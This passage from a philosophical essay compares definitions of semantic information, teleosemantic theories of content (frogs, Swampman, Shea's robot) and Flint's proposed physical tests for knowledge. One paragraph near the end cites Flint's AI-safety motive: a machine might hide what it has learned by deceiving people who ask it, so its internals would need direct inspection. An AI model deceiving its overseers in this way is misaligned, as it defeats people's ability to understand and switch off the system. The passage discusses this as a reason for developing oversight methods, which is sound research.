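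As worded, the use-based definition does not count the rewired creature's R as information, because the response has to serve an outcome that counts as success. If the definition required only that scrambling the state would change the creature's success, for better or worse, then a state that varied with pollen and closed the creature's airways would also be information for the creature, though it looks much more like a defect.

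It seems better to keep the condition but apply it to how the system uses the state over the long run. Someone who has just put on prism glasses has used the same visual signals successfully for years, so the signals are still information. A creature that had always moved away from its food would have no such record, and it would be odd to say it was pursuing food.

### Foraging agents and thresholds

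Kolchinsky and Wolpert also defined a version of their measure for information that a system picks up over time. Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues applied it to a simulated forager in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (2023). The forager crosses a square 100 units wide that contains about a thousand items of food, which decay and reappear in random places. It burns fuel as it moves and dies when the fuel runs out. When an item comes within 4 units, the forager turns towards it and travels in a straight line until it is within 1 unit of some food, which it eats.

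The researchers measured viability as the forager's average lifetime. They scrambled the information by adding noise to the turn. At noise level η, the direction could be wrong by up to 180η degrees either way, with all errors equally likely, so each sighting supplied log₂(1/η) bits. They simulated 10,000 foragers at each of 200 noise levels.

A small amount of noise hardly affected the foragers' lifetimes, but beyond a critical level their lifetimes fell steeply. This critical level follows from geometry. A forager that sees food at distance R and can collect it from distance r will reach it if the error in its direction is no more than arcsin(r/R). (This R is a distance and not the creature's internal state.) The critical noise level is therefore

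η_c = (1/π) arcsin(r/R)

With r = 1 and R = 4, the largest safe error is about 14.5 degrees, which gives a critical noise level of 0.080, or 3.64 bits per sighting. Sowinski and colleagues call this the semantic threshold. A perfect sensor would supply unlimited bits, but those beyond 3.64 add almost nothing to the forager's lifetime. The threshold did not change when the researchers varied the forager's speed or tried other search strategies, such as a random walk.

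However, lifetimes fall slightly even below the critical noise level, because a forager that is a little off course takes a longer path to its food. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition allows no loss of viability, so if it is applied strictly, every bit would count as semantic. To get a threshold at 3.64 bits, someone has to decide how large a loss to ignore.

*Exo-Daisy World* (Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank, 2024) looked for a similar threshold on a simulated planet with black daisies, which absorb sunlight and warm the planet, and white daisies, which reflect sunlight and cool it. Together they keep the temperature suitable for daisies as the star brightens. The paper treated the daisies as the agent and the temperature and starlight as its environment, and measured viability as the share of habitable land that the daisies covered. Viability rose sharply when the mutual information between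 agent and environment reached about 2.5 bits and again at about 3.5 bits, out of a maximum of 4.64, though these figures depend on how the paper divided the variables into ranges.

The researchers did not scramble anything, so this is much weaker evidence than the forager's threshold, and they do not claim a strict threshold. Part of the pattern also has a simpler explanation, in which low viability causes low mutual information rather than the reverse. If all the daisies are dead, their number does not vary, so it cannot carry information about the temperature.

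Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, review these models and work on networks of coupled oscillators, where the threshold depended on how the network was connected. They argue that using semantic information is one of the most distinctive features of life, and discuss testing the idea in synthetic cells. So far, the thresholds they report come from models whose builders decided what counts as viability. Researchers can calculate the measure in these models, but the results are not evidence that real organisms have such thresholds.

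### Meaning, demons and configurations

Rovelli (2016), in *Meaning = Information + Evolution*, built on an early version of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's model. Rovelli starts with physical correlation. Each end of a compass needle can be a north or a south pole, but the two ends can't be the same, so only two of the four combinations are possible and each end has 1 bit about the other. A correlation between an organism and its environment becomes directly meaningful if erasing it would change the organism's chance of survival. Rovelli measures its significance as

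M = P̃ − P

where P is the probability of dying with the correlation in place and P̃ is the probability of dying without it. If missing one meal killed the creature, R's significance would be 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. For the rewired creature it would be −0.4. By the formula, R is directly meaningful in both cases, since the two probabilities only have to differ, but when Rovelli explains the idea, the meaningful correlations are those that contribute to survival.

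A bacterium surrounded by food will not starve whichever way it swims. Rovelli calls its knowledge of where the food is indirectly meaningful, because that knowledge could affect survival in other circumstances. Reading a newspaper can be meaningful in the same way. This extension to indirect cases is necessary to cover ordinary examples of information, but it needs some limit, because even Q could help the creature survive if its body changed so that something responded to Q.

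Rovelli also explains how information can be false on a particular occasion. A state means "food is on the right" if it makes the bacterium swim right, and it is false if the food is on the left. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's account lacks such an explanation, but Rovelli's makes content depend entirely on the response. In the rewired creature, R pointing left would mean that the food was on the right.

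*Does purely physical information have meaning?* (2020), a comment on Rovelli's paper, points out that Shannon defined a measure of information, not information itself. Rovelli can accept this, because he had already suggested that "correlation" would be a better word for the physical part of the account. In *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024), he described even knowledge as "a peculiar form of correlation".

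Van Hateren (2014), in *What does Maxwell's demon want from life?*, reaches the need for a goal from physics. Maxwell's demon is an imaginary being that extracts useful energy from a gas by observing its molecules. In Leo Szilard's version, a cylinder contains a single molecule. The demon finds out which half it is in, stores this as 1 bit, and attaches a weight to a piston so that the molecule's pressure lifts the weight. (Resetting the memory costs at least as much energy as the demon gains, so this does not break the second law of thermodynamics.)

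Van Hateren adds an "anti-demon" that stores the same bit but puts the weight on the other side, which wastes energy. A third demon stores the bit and then tosses a coin to decide where to put the weight. The anti-demon is like the rewired creature, and the coin-tossing demon's bit goes unused, like Q. All three demons make the same measurement, so van Hateren concludes that a bit produces useful energy only when a system has a suitable goal.

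Van Hateren thinks that natural selection alone gives organisms only "as if" goals, in the sense that an excited atom "tends to" lose energy. In this model, a genuine goal appears when organisms carry an internal estimate of their own fitness and respond to it. Those with a low estimate produce offspring that vary more, which gives some of their descendants a chance to do better. Information is functional if it is expected to serve a genuine goal of its user. Van Hateren considers functional information objective because the difference between survival and extinction is objective. All other information is "formal", meaning that it is a tool for analysing a system and plays no causal role in that system.

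It isn't clear why an internal estimate should turn an apparent goal into a genuine one. A thermostat also responds to an internal variable, and van Hateren holds that a machine's goals belong to the people who design and use it. The survival of a line of organisms is an objective fact, but it doesn't establish that survival was the line's goal.

Biologists also use "functional information" for a different quantity, which Jack Szostak's group introduced in 2003. If F is the fraction of a system's possible configurations that perform some function at least as well as a chosen standard, its functional information is −log₂ F. For example, there are four fixed ways to connect R to the creature's movement: follow R, do the opposite, always go left or always go right. Only following R achieves 90% success, so F is 1/4 and the functional information is 2 bits. These bits measure how rare good wiring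 is and do not represent the food or anything else.

### Is survival the right goal?

Researchers disagree about how far viability comes from the system itself. Sowinski and colleagues describe it as "endogenously defined" in the forager, and Bartlett and colleagues call it an emergent property of the system's dynamics. But Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist chooses the viability function. They defend this by saying that viability applies to any physical system, that almost any other goal requires the system to keep existing, and that it may be possible to derive a viability function from the system's dynamics.

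Kolchinsky and Wolpert's description is more accurate. The forager's dynamics determine how long it lives, but the researchers chose to measure lifetime. Once someone has fixed the viability function, whether scrambling a state reduces viability is an objective matter. Survival is a much less arbitrary goal for a living thing than the experimenter's wish that it lose weight, but survival still has to be the right goal for explaining what the system does.

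Survival may be too coarse to determine what a state is about. Scrambling helps decide whether R represents the food or its smell, which frequencies alone could not settle. If an experimenter moved the smell to a random side, success would fall to 50% if R kept tracking the smell but stay at 90% if R kept tracking the food. So success depends on R matching the food. But if only survival counts, this match matters only because food nourishes the creature, and we could equally say that R represents nourishment or whatever keeps the creature alive. A state that responds to hawks would also represent something about staying alive, even though information about hawks is very different from information about food.

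The measure can also discard differences that an agent responds to. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's agent walks to the second or the fourth location, depending on where it takes the food to be. It can eat from where it starts in both cases, so the difference between them is meaningless by this measure, although someone explaining where the agent went would need that difference.

A goal can also conflict with survival. McGregor and colleagues mention that some writers count guided torpedoes as agents. A torpedo succeeds by destroying itself, so scrambling its information about its target would probably make it last longer, and by this measure the information has a negative value. Similarly, a honeybee that stings a mammal to defend its colony usually dies. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's procedure would work just as well if it measured hits on the target or the colony's survival instead of viability, but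 then someone would have to justify that choice of goal.

Even in biology, what counts as good use of information depends on whose success we measure. Bartlett and colleagues describe research on the fitness value of information, which is how much a signal can increase a population's growth. Suppose that every member of a population receives the same R, all the food is on one side each season, and any offspring that go to the other side die. An individual does best to follow R. But if every member followed R, the population would die out the first time R was wrong. In the long run, the population grows fastest if 90% of the offspring go to the side R indicates and 10% go to the other. R then adds 0.531 doublings per generation to the best growth possible without it, and this gain equals R's mutual information with the food.

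The time span τ matters as well. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's agent begins with enough energy for five steps, and its world contains one unit of food, which provides energy for five more. After three steps no agent has starved, whatever it knew. After five, agents with scrambled information have begun to die, and by the tenth step every agent is dead. The same knowledge makes a large difference to survival over five steps but none over three or ten.

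For humans, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest a time span between about 100 milliseconds, the fastest reaction time, and 100 years. They also propose a more objective method, choosing the time span, the boundary between system and environment, and the starting conditions that maximise the system's semantic information or its value. But the starting conditions that make a creature's information most valuable might be ones that neither it nor its ancestors had ever encountered.

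## How teleosemantics assigns content, and how the definition differs

Teleosemantic theories avoid this problem by using the conditions that a creature and its ancestors actually encountered. On these theories, what R represents depends on the functions of the cells that produce it or of the muscles that respond to it. The use-based definition doesn't specify what R represents, because we can establish that the creature uses R without establishing exactly what R is about.

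### Selected functions

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals have hearts today, because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Pumping is therefore the heart's selected function. In an influential 1991 definition, the philosopher Karen Neander identified a body part's function with whatever earlier parts of the same type did that led natural selection to favour the genes behind them.

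A part can have a function that it fails to perform. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can't secrete any. A part can also lose a function. Penguins' flippers no longer have the function of flight, so some philosophers count only recent selection when they assign functions. Most defenders of teleosemantics regard these claims about function as descriptive. Calling a gland defective compares it with what such glands did in the past and doesn't imply anything about what anyone ought to do.

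Teleosemantics deals with error by making a state's content depend on a function, so the state keeps that content when something goes wrong. The wind doesn't change the functions of R's cells or the creature's muscles, so R can still mean that the food is on the left when the food is on the right.

Selected functions can come from learning as well as evolution, because learning can preserve a response for its effects. Some philosophers also include cultural transmission and competition between connections in the brain. Ruth Millikan adds that new things can inherit functions from the mechanisms that make them. An octopus may produce a skin pattern that no octopus has ever had, but the pattern still has the function of hiding the octopus, because the mechanism that made it has that function.

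Artiga, in *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*, states a general form of the theory. A state M is a representation if it meets three conditions:

1. M comes between a sender and a receiver.
2. The sender has the function of producing M when some state of the world S is the case.
3. The receiver has the function of doing A when the sender produces M.

Meerkats, for example, have different alarm calls for mammalian predators, snakes and birds, and respond to each in a different way. The snake call means there is a snake because the response to it helped earlier meerkats escape snakes. Tree rings have no receiver in the tree, and Q has none in the creature, so neither is a representation under teleosemantics. The use-based definition excludes both for much the same reason.

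The main versions of teleosemantics disagree about which functions determine content, and philosophers usually compare them by asking about the signal inside a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things. The frog's visual system is the sender and its motor system is the receiver. Suppose a frog snaps a hundred times, at 95 flies and five pellets, and one of the pellets happens to be nutritious.

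### Dretske: indicators that learning recruits

Dretske's theory of the 1980s kept the earlier theory's strict relation, now called indication, but allowed for error by adding a function to it. A fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much fuel is in the tank, so it misrepresents the level if it sticks at full when the tank is not full.

Dretske's 1988 book, *Explaining Behavior*, describes how learning can give an internal state such a function. Suppose a young creature has cells that are active only when food is on its left, but that don't yet affect its movements. It sometimes happens to turn left while they are active, and finds food. Learning then strengthens the connection between the cells and the turn because of what the cells indicate. If they had been active at random, turning left while they were active would not have led to food so reliably. As an earlier edition of the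 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes the view, a state represents a condition if learning or selection recruited it both for indicating that condition and for causing a movement.

The account makes content relevant to behaviour, as Ramsey demanded. The cells now cause a left turn because they indicated food on the left. The account also explains how an idle state could become a representation, since Q is a reliable indicator that learning could recruit. R is a worse candidate by Dretske's strict standard because it is sometimes wrong.

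Dretske had already found a difficulty in some marine bacteria that live without oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, which guide them down into sediment that has little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upward, which kills them. This is misrepresentation if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is less oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. In 1986 Dretske proposed that a state has a definite distant content only in a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, because then no fixed list of nearby cues could be the content instead. Barry Loewer replied that the list becomes fixed at death, when learning ends.

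The same difficulty arises for the frog. If all the small, dark, moving things in its ancestors' habitat were flies, the signal indicated both flies and specks, and could have the function of indicating either. If some of them were not flies, the signal never guaranteed a fly, so by the strict standard it never indicated flies. Dretske's 1988 account also holds that content can explain behaviour only if it is acquired through learning, but frogs inherit the snap. The account therefore gives the frog's signal no definite content that would explain why the frog snaps.

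### Millikan and Papineau: what the consumer needs

Millikan finds a signal's content through its consumer's function, which is what past consumers of that type did that caused them to persist or spread. She asks how the signals had to correspond to the world for those consumers to perform this function in the usual way. For example, when a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped earlier beavers only when there was danger, so a splash at a particular place and time means that there is danger there and then.

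The consumer of the frog's signal is the mechanism that catches prey, and its function is to feed the frog. The mechanism fed the frog in the past when there was food where the frog snapped. Millikan therefore takes the signal to mean that there is frog food at that place and time. On her account, the frog is wrong about four of the five pellets and right about the nutritious one.

This theory has two advantages over Dretske's. The signal only had to coincide with food often enough for frogs to benefit, not make food certain. The theory also makes the signal represent the distant food rather than the light coming from it, because light does not feed a frog. But the frog also needed gravity and oxygen to feed, so we need a reason to leave these out of the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* suggest including only conditions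 that normally vary with the signal, which excludes gravity.

Conditions that do vary are harder to exclude. An infected fly would not have helped the frog, nor would a healthy one with a hungry crow standing nearby. The content might therefore have to be "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the visual system could have the function of producing signals with such specific content only if it were sensitive to cues about infection and crows, and it receives no such cues. This limit is reasonable, but it makes content depend on what the producer can detect as well as on what the consumer needs.

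David Papineau originally explained the content of beliefs in terms of the content of desires. A desire's content is the effect for which selection or learning favoured it, and a belief's content is roughly the condition under which actions based on it would satisfy the desires it combines with. If I want food and a belief leads me to go to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge. Since most actions depend on several beliefs, Papineau assigns truth conditions to whole sets of beliefs and works out each belief's content by comparing the sets that include it.

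Papineau once doubted that the states of creatures without beliefs and desires had definite contents at all. *Teleosemantics* (Papineau 2016) extends the theory to simpler signals, such as a monkey's alarm call, whose truth conditions depend on the behaviour of the monkeys that hear it. A signal's content is now the condition that ensures that the consumer's behaviour fulfils its "specific function", roughly the most immediate effect that the consumer is responsible for as a single component. For the frog, this would probably give a content close to Millikan's, but that depends on whether we take the snapping mechanism's specific function to be feeding the frog or only catching what is in front of it.

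### Neander: what the producer responds to

Neander thinks the content of a sensory state depends on what its producer has the function of responding to. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement. It can't detect whether something is nutritious, so natural selection can't have favoured it for detecting that. The signal therefore means that there is something small, dark and moving, so it is true of all five pellets.

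Light from the speck also causes the signal, as does every other stage between the speck and the brain. Neander excludes these nearer causes by adding the condition that natural selection favoured responding to the light because this was a means of responding to the speck, and not the other way round. Applied to R, this condition would select the object that gives off the smell over the smell itself.

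A frog can still make mistakes on this theory. Frogs with damage to the thalamus try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs, neither of which is a small, dark, moving speck. Neander also argues that such contents suit the science of vision, in which the brain represents an object's visible features before it represents anything deeper. But if the signal is true of every pellet, its truth or falsity can't explain why a frog that lives among pellets starves.

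Paul Pietroski invented a case that separates the two approaches. The kimu are creatures with a brain state that responds to red. They like this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the rising sun, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Natural selection favoured the brain state only because it kept the kimu away from snorf. The state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction on Millikan's theory, and red on Neander's. Pietroski points out that the kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag, and might not recognise a snorf if they met one.

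Pietroski's description is more natural, but perhaps because we imagine the kimu enjoying the colour as we would. For a bare mechanism that turns towards red, it is much less clear that the content is "red". We would mention red to explain how the mechanism selects a direction, and snorfs to explain why going that way benefited the kimu.

### Shea: relations that a system exploits

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts from the idea that representations are supposed to explain how a system succeeds and why it sometimes fails. Success means achieving outcomes that Shea calls task functions. The system must produce such an outcome robustly, meaning in response to different inputs and in different circumstances. Evolution, learning or a contribution to the organism's own survival must also have stabilized the behaviour that produces the outcome, or a designer must have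 intended the outcome. Internal states have content when their relations to the world explain how the system achieves these outcomes. The relation may be a correlation or a match in structure, like that between a map and a landscape.

Shea illustrates this with a simple robot that moves along a line to a charger. An internal state r tracks its position and another state t is fixed at the charger's position. The robot computes

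δ = t − r

and δ controls its wheels, so that it stops when δ is 0. Suppose the charger is at 10 and the robot is at 4. Then δ is 6 and the robot moves forward. If a fault makes r too high by 2, δ reaches 0 when the robot is at 8, and it stops short of the charger. We can explain this failure by saying that r misrepresented the robot's position.

In the frog's case, the task function is catching a fly at a particular place. The signal's correlation with flies directly explains how the frog does this, while its correlation with patterns on the retina explains it only because those patterns correlate with flies. The fact that flies are small and black didn't help any frog survive, so "little black thing" isn't the content. The content isn't "something worth eating" either, because frogs use other internal states to catch other kinds of prey. Shea concludes that the signal means there is something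 "flyish" at that place, and that there is no fact about whether this means a fly or a flying nutritious object. The frog is therefore definitely wrong about four pellets, and there may be no fact about whether it is wrong about the fifth. Shea finds this acceptable in such a simple system, which seems right.

The robustness requirement also excludes the firing pin of a gun. The trigger always moves the pin in the same way, so mentioning distant outcomes adds nothing to the causal explanation. A plant that closed its flowers only when the temperature changed would fail for a similar reason, although one that also responded to light would barely qualify. A flytrap that closed only when something touched it would presumably fail too, so Shea's account is stricter here than the use-based definition.

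### Where the use-based definition differs

On all these theories, as on the use-based definition, correlation alone isn't representation. But on most of them content depends on history, while the definition concerns what a system does with a state now, or has been doing over its life. Suppose an injury cuts the connection between R and the creature's muscles. R keeps its selected function, as a damaged gland does, so it still has content on most teleosemantic theories. On the use-based definition, R has become idle like Q. Now suppose instead that a mutation connects Q to the muscles of a newborn creature, which then finds food every time. The creature uses Q from its first meal, but Q has no selected function until learning or evolution preserves the connection because of its success.

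The use-based definition seems better for explaining what a creature can do now, and teleosemantics for explaining what has gone wrong when a creature is injured. A doctor examining the injured creature would want to say that R still indicates where the food is but no longer reaches the muscles.

They also differ over dependence. The use-based definition requires only dependence across many trials, whereas Neander requires the content to be a cause of the state. For Shea, a correlation is enough, even if what is represented doesn't help cause the state. Millikan's original theory involves only a correspondence on the past occasions that explain the consumer's success. In a place where the wind never dropped, R could therefore keep its content on Millikan's theory after it stopped carrying any information about the food.

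The most important difference is that the use-based definition determines whether a state is information but not exactly what its content is. The frog's signal depends on flies and on specks, the motor system uses it, and scrambling it would leave the frog hungry. Everyone in this debate can accept these facts and still disagree about how many mistakes the frog made. It made none if the signal means "small, dark, moving thing", four if it means "frog food", and five if it means "fly", the content Manolo Martínez proposes.

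Neander and Millikan disagree about whether content depends on what the producer detects or on what the consumer needs, and more experiments wouldn't settle this. An experimenter could show that the frog ignores flies painted to match the background and snaps at nutritious pellets, but Neander and Millikan would both expect those results. The definition therefore needs a theory of content to determine what a used state is about and which of the system's actions are based on error.

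The goal condition favours the theories of Millikan, Papineau and Shea over Neander's, because it suggests that a state represents whatever has to be the case for the response to achieve the goal. But it does not pick out a single content, because one response serves a series of outcomes, such as catching a speck, swallowing food and surviving until the breeding season. Neander has a similar example in which a change to an antelope's haemoglobin improved its oxygen uptake, which let it graze on higher ground, which improved its health and chances of reproducing. Natural selection favoured the change for all of these effects. To get one content, we need a rule for choosing among the outcomes, such as Papineau's specific function or Shea's preference for the most direct explanation.

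Connecting content to success also means that what looks like a useful mistake can count as a true representation. Christopher Peacocke imagines a creature whose internal state for "predator 20 feet away" becomes active when the predator is 30 feet away, so the creature runs faster and survives more often. On Millikan's theory, if the state has no other use and the faster escape suits a predator at 30 feet, the state means "30 feet" and is true. Shea accepts this result for simple creatures. It seems right for them, because only the creature's running could give the state the meaning "20 feet", and that running suits a predator at 30 feet.

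Some recent versions of teleosemantics are closer to the use-based definition because they don't rely on a history of selection. For Gualtiero Piccinini, a sensory state represents that something is so if its producer has the function of making it carry that information and the state can guide behaviour with respect to that fact. He defines functions as regular contributions to an organism's goals, which include survival, reproduction and helping relatives. His account covers dependence, use and goal, and also specifies the content. Bence Nanay goes further and defines a trait's function by what would contribute to the organism's fitness. Both views probably combine better with the definition than Millikan's does, provided that Piccinini and Nanay can specify which circumstances count in deciding what would help an organism.

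Tyler Burge objects that teleosemantics finds representations in bacteria and plants, where simpler descriptions explain just as much. The objection applies at least as well to the use-based definition. Peter Schulte suggests restricting sensory representation to systems with perceptual constancy, such as the ability to register an object's size as the same at different distances. A defender of the use-based definition could adopt this restriction, but would then have to stop calling the information in a flytrap "representation".

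### Swampman

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that a chance collision of particles in a swamp produced an exact duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, would walk into Davidson's house, greet Davidson's friends and appear to discuss philosophy. But none of Swampman's parts has a history of selection or learning, so standard teleosemantic theories imply that his brain states have no content and that he has no beliefs. Most people find this hard to accept.

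The use-based definition appears to avoid this result. If a branch falls towards Swampman, the branch changes the state of his brain, the change makes him duck, and ducking keeps him alive. He therefore has information about the branch on his first day, provided that survival can be his goal without any past. If the goal condition requires a record of successful use, he has no such information until he has built up that record.

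Dretske and Millikan both defend teleosemantics against the Swampman objection. Dretske imagined that a storm in a junkyard assembled a copy of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" never moved. We might call the gauge broken, but it isn't failing to do anything, because nobody designed it to do anything. Dretske thinks we should correct our intuitions about Swampman in the same way. Millikan argues that Swampman doesn't belong to the historical kind *Homo sapiens*, so what we know about people would apply to him only by luck. Shea answers that Swampman would fall off a cliff just as people do, and that Millikan hasn't explained why content, unlike falling, should depend on ancestry.

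Papineau compares teleosemantics to the discovery that water is H₂O. He takes it to be a theory about what beliefs are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen, so an imaginary case can't refute it. This is a fair defence of the theory as science, but it is less satisfying as an account of what makes a state a representation, since Papineau allows that something without the right history might have been one.

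Shea gives a better argument for history, using two simple systems that arose by accident. Catcher reaches out and catches moving objects. Misser reaches slightly to one side, so objects always glance off the edge of its hand. Both produce their outcomes robustly. Shea thinks that if a chance event then made Catcher behave exactly like Misser, nothing about its present behaviour would settle whether it was making mistakes or succeeding at something new. There would be an answer if catching things had helped Catcher survive or had shaped its learning.

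One could reply that catching is success because it would feed the system, whatever its history. Shea objects that almost any behaviour would be beneficial in some environment, and that we need history to say which environment counts. This objection seems too strong when a system is already in a particular environment and needs particular things from it. But Shea is right that future benefits can't explain why the system is wired as it is.

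Requiring history is also less of a problem in Shea's version. The relevant history can be very recent, so a simple swamp creature would begin to acquire contents as soon as its behaviour had helped it survive or learn. Shea limits the theory to fairly simple, unconscious representations, and allows that Swampman's conscious thoughts might have content immediately.

Abram Demski replaces selection history with the broader idea of optimisation. For him, a thing means whatever something has optimised it to reflect. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* distinguishes two senses of "optimised". A thing is historically optimised if some process, such as evolution or a person, shaped it. It is structurally optimised if we can predict its features well by assuming that it serves a purpose, however it came about. Swampman's thoughts are structurally optimised, because we can predict a great deal about them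 by assuming that they fit the world.

Structural optimisation has the awkward consequence that accidental patterns can have meaning. Somewhere in the universe, drifting gas has probably formed the shape "1+1=2" for an instant. The hypothesis that the shape has a purpose predicts it very well, so the gas would mean that one and one make two. Historical optimisation excludes the gas, but it also excludes Swampman's first thoughts. Demski treats this as a choice between definitions, and adds that Swampman's brain would soon start optimising his thoughts itself, as he looked around and corrected them. This agrees with Shea's answer, though Demski reaches it by counting thinking as a kind of optimisation.

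James Diacoumis, who raised the original objection to Demski's view, replies that we can include Swampman without including the gas. Swampman has mechanisms that produce internal states and others that respond to them, and the gas has neither. The use-based definition includes Swampman and excludes the gas for the same reason. But Diacoumis concedes that without history there may be many candidates for the consumer, and therefore for the content. So under the use-based definition, it is easier to count Swampman's brain states as information than to determine what they are about.

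### Can functions provide truth conditions?

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue that teleosemantics can't explain content. A frog may have the function of responding to flies, but in their view this gives it only a responsive relation to flies, not a state that can be true or false of them. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that this objection succeeds only if teleosemantics is subject to two criteria for content. One is that content must be able to be true or false. The other is intensionality, which means that two descriptions can differ in content even when they pick out the same things.

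On the first criterion, a critic can point out that falsity requires more than malfunction, since a heart that stops pumping has failed at its function but isn't false. Millikan's theory adds a further requirement. The frog has different signals for different places and times, and each has to match a different state of the world for the snap to succeed in the usual way. A heartbeat doesn't have to match anything in this sense. When the frog snaps at an inedible pellet, the state its signal has to match is absent, so it seems reasonable to call the signal false. Someone who reserves "true" and "false" for sentences and beliefs could call it inaccurate instead.

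Intensionality is harder to achieve. Selection can distinguish some properties that always occur together, such as a heart's pumping and thumping, because only one of them may have helped. But suppose a fly is at a certain spot, which is also my favourite spot in the garden. I could believe that the fly is at that spot without believing that it is at my favourite spot, if I didn't realise they were the same. Nothing in the frog corresponds to this difference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, teleosemantic theories generally concern what a state refers to, not how a thinker conceives of it, so most of them don't claim to explain this.

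The objection is therefore stronger against a complete theory of human thought than against an account of what frogs represent. Neither teleosemantics nor the use-based definition has yet explained how people think about democracy or quarks. But the definition requires only that a used state can be wrong about something, and teleosemantics can explain how that is possible.

### Five cases

Whether teleosemantics assigns content to a state can depend on where functions come from. When Shea's robot is newly built, its state r already varies with its position, and its wheels respond to the difference between r and t, but it has no evolutionary past and hasn't learned anything. If a designer's intentions can supply functions, r has content immediately, but that content derives from someone who already has thoughts. Once the robot has recharged a few times, reaching the charger has helped to keep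 it going, and the robot has a function that doesn't depend on the designer. Training could also supply such a function, if it counts as a form of selection.

The table compares this robot with the other cases.

| Case | Shannon information | Use-based definition | Teleosemantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree rings | They carry information about the tree's age. | They are not information for the tree. | They have no content, because nothing in the tree has the function of responding to them. |
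| The idle state Q | It carries 1 bit about the food's side. | It is not information for the creature. | It has no content, unless it had a use in the past that gave it a function. |
| The frog's signal when it snaps at an inedible pellet | The signal carries information about flies on average, but is neither true nor false. | The signal is information for the frog, but the definition doesn't settle whether it is false. | The signal is false on Millikan's theory and true on Neander's. |
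| Swampman on his first day | His brain states carry information, once someone chooses the probabilities. | He has information, unless having a goal requires a history. | His brain states have no content on standard theories, though he may soon acquire some. |
| A newly built robot | Its state r carries information about its position. | It has information once it uses r, if reaching the charger counts as its goal. | Its state r has content if design can supply functions. Otherwise it needs a history of its own. |

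## What must be added before a system knows something

On the use-based definition, a newly built robot has information about its position as soon as it uses r to steer. Most people would still hesitate to say that it knows where it is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* distinguishes knowing that something is so, as when Susan knows that Alyssa is a musician, from acquaintance, as when Susan knows Alyssa. Philosophers disagree about how either relates to knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle. In the meadow described earlier, where the food is usually on the left, a creature that always goes left does as well as one that follows R. We could say that it knows how to find food there, but nothing inside it varies with where the food is, so it doesn't know that the food is on the left today.

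A security camera can store a record of a burglary, but it can't act on that record. R is more than a record because the creature acts on it. It is harder to say whether that is enough for the creature to know that the food is on the left.

### Flint's four definitions

Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, looked for a physical difference between knowledge and a mere record. The motive was AI safety: if a robot vacuum cleaner had unexpectedly learned a lot about human psychology, its owner might want to switch it off. Asking the machine wouldn't help if it was trying to deceive people, so Flint wanted a definition that applied directly to its internals. The definition also couldn't assume which parts of the world were agents or computers. Flint wanted to use it to tell whether knowledge was accumulating in a given region of a closed system, such as a corner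 of a shipping container full of animals, plants and computers. Flint tried four definitions and found a counterexample to each.

The first proposed addition was resemblance. On this view, a region accumulates knowledge if it comes to look more like the rest of the system, as a chart does when a sailor adds more of the coastline. But a computer can store the same chart as a pattern of electrical charges that looks nothing like a coast.

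Defining knowledge as mutual information counts the computer as knowing the coast, because its memory would vary with the coast's shape however it encoded the chart. But the definition also counts almost everything else as knowing something. For example, light reflected from the Earth strikes a rock in orbit and changes its surface at the subatomic level. This gives the rock an enormous amount of mutual information with human affairs, but the rock knows nothing about them.

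To exclude the rock, Flint turned to digital abstraction layers. A digital abstraction layer groups a system's detailed physical states so that the current group is enough to predict the next one. The electrons in a computer's memory cell can be arranged in many ways, but we only need to know whether each cell holds a 0 or a 1 to predict the computer's next step. On the third definition, knowledge is the mutual information between these coarser states and the detailed state of the world. The traces on the rock no longer count as knowledge, because they don't form such a layer. But a computer that records everything it observes would accumulate more knowledge than a person who forgets the observations but builds models from them and acts on those models. This is because of the data processing inequality, by which computing a model from a recording can't increase its mutual information with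 the world.

The fourth definition, from Flint's (2021) *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, is the closest to the use-based definition. A system accumulates knowledge when its actions become increasingly fine-tuned to one state of its environment. Flint's example is a computer that searches the sky for a satellite and has only enough power to send it one message. At first the computer has about the same chance of success wherever the satellite is. As it combines more observations into an estimate, its success depends increasingly on the satellite being where it estimates. Knowledge therefore makes the computer less robust to surprises, although we usually think of knowledge as making an agent more flexible.

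Flint turns this into a test. We let an agent operate in one environment, "kidnap" it into another, and compare its performance there with that of an agent that started there. The worse the kidnapped agent does by comparison, the more it knew about the first environment. Suppose a go-kart uses a camera to plan its turns. If we replace a right turn with a left turn just as it enters, it will take the turn badly. A simpler go-kart drives straight until it bumps into a wall and then corrects its course, so the swap doesn't affect its performance. Adding a hard drive that records data from many sensors doesn't change this result, even though it gives the simple go-kart more mutual information with the track than the one that plans.

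To apply the test to the creature, we move the food to the other side after R has settled but before the creature moves. The creature then finds the food 10% of the time, compared with 90% if the food had been there from the start, a loss of 80 percentage points. If R changed instantly when the food moved, the creature would lose nothing and the test would find no knowledge, although the creature would still starve without R. The test is therefore stricter than the use-based definition in that it detects only information that a system keeps acting on after the world has changed.

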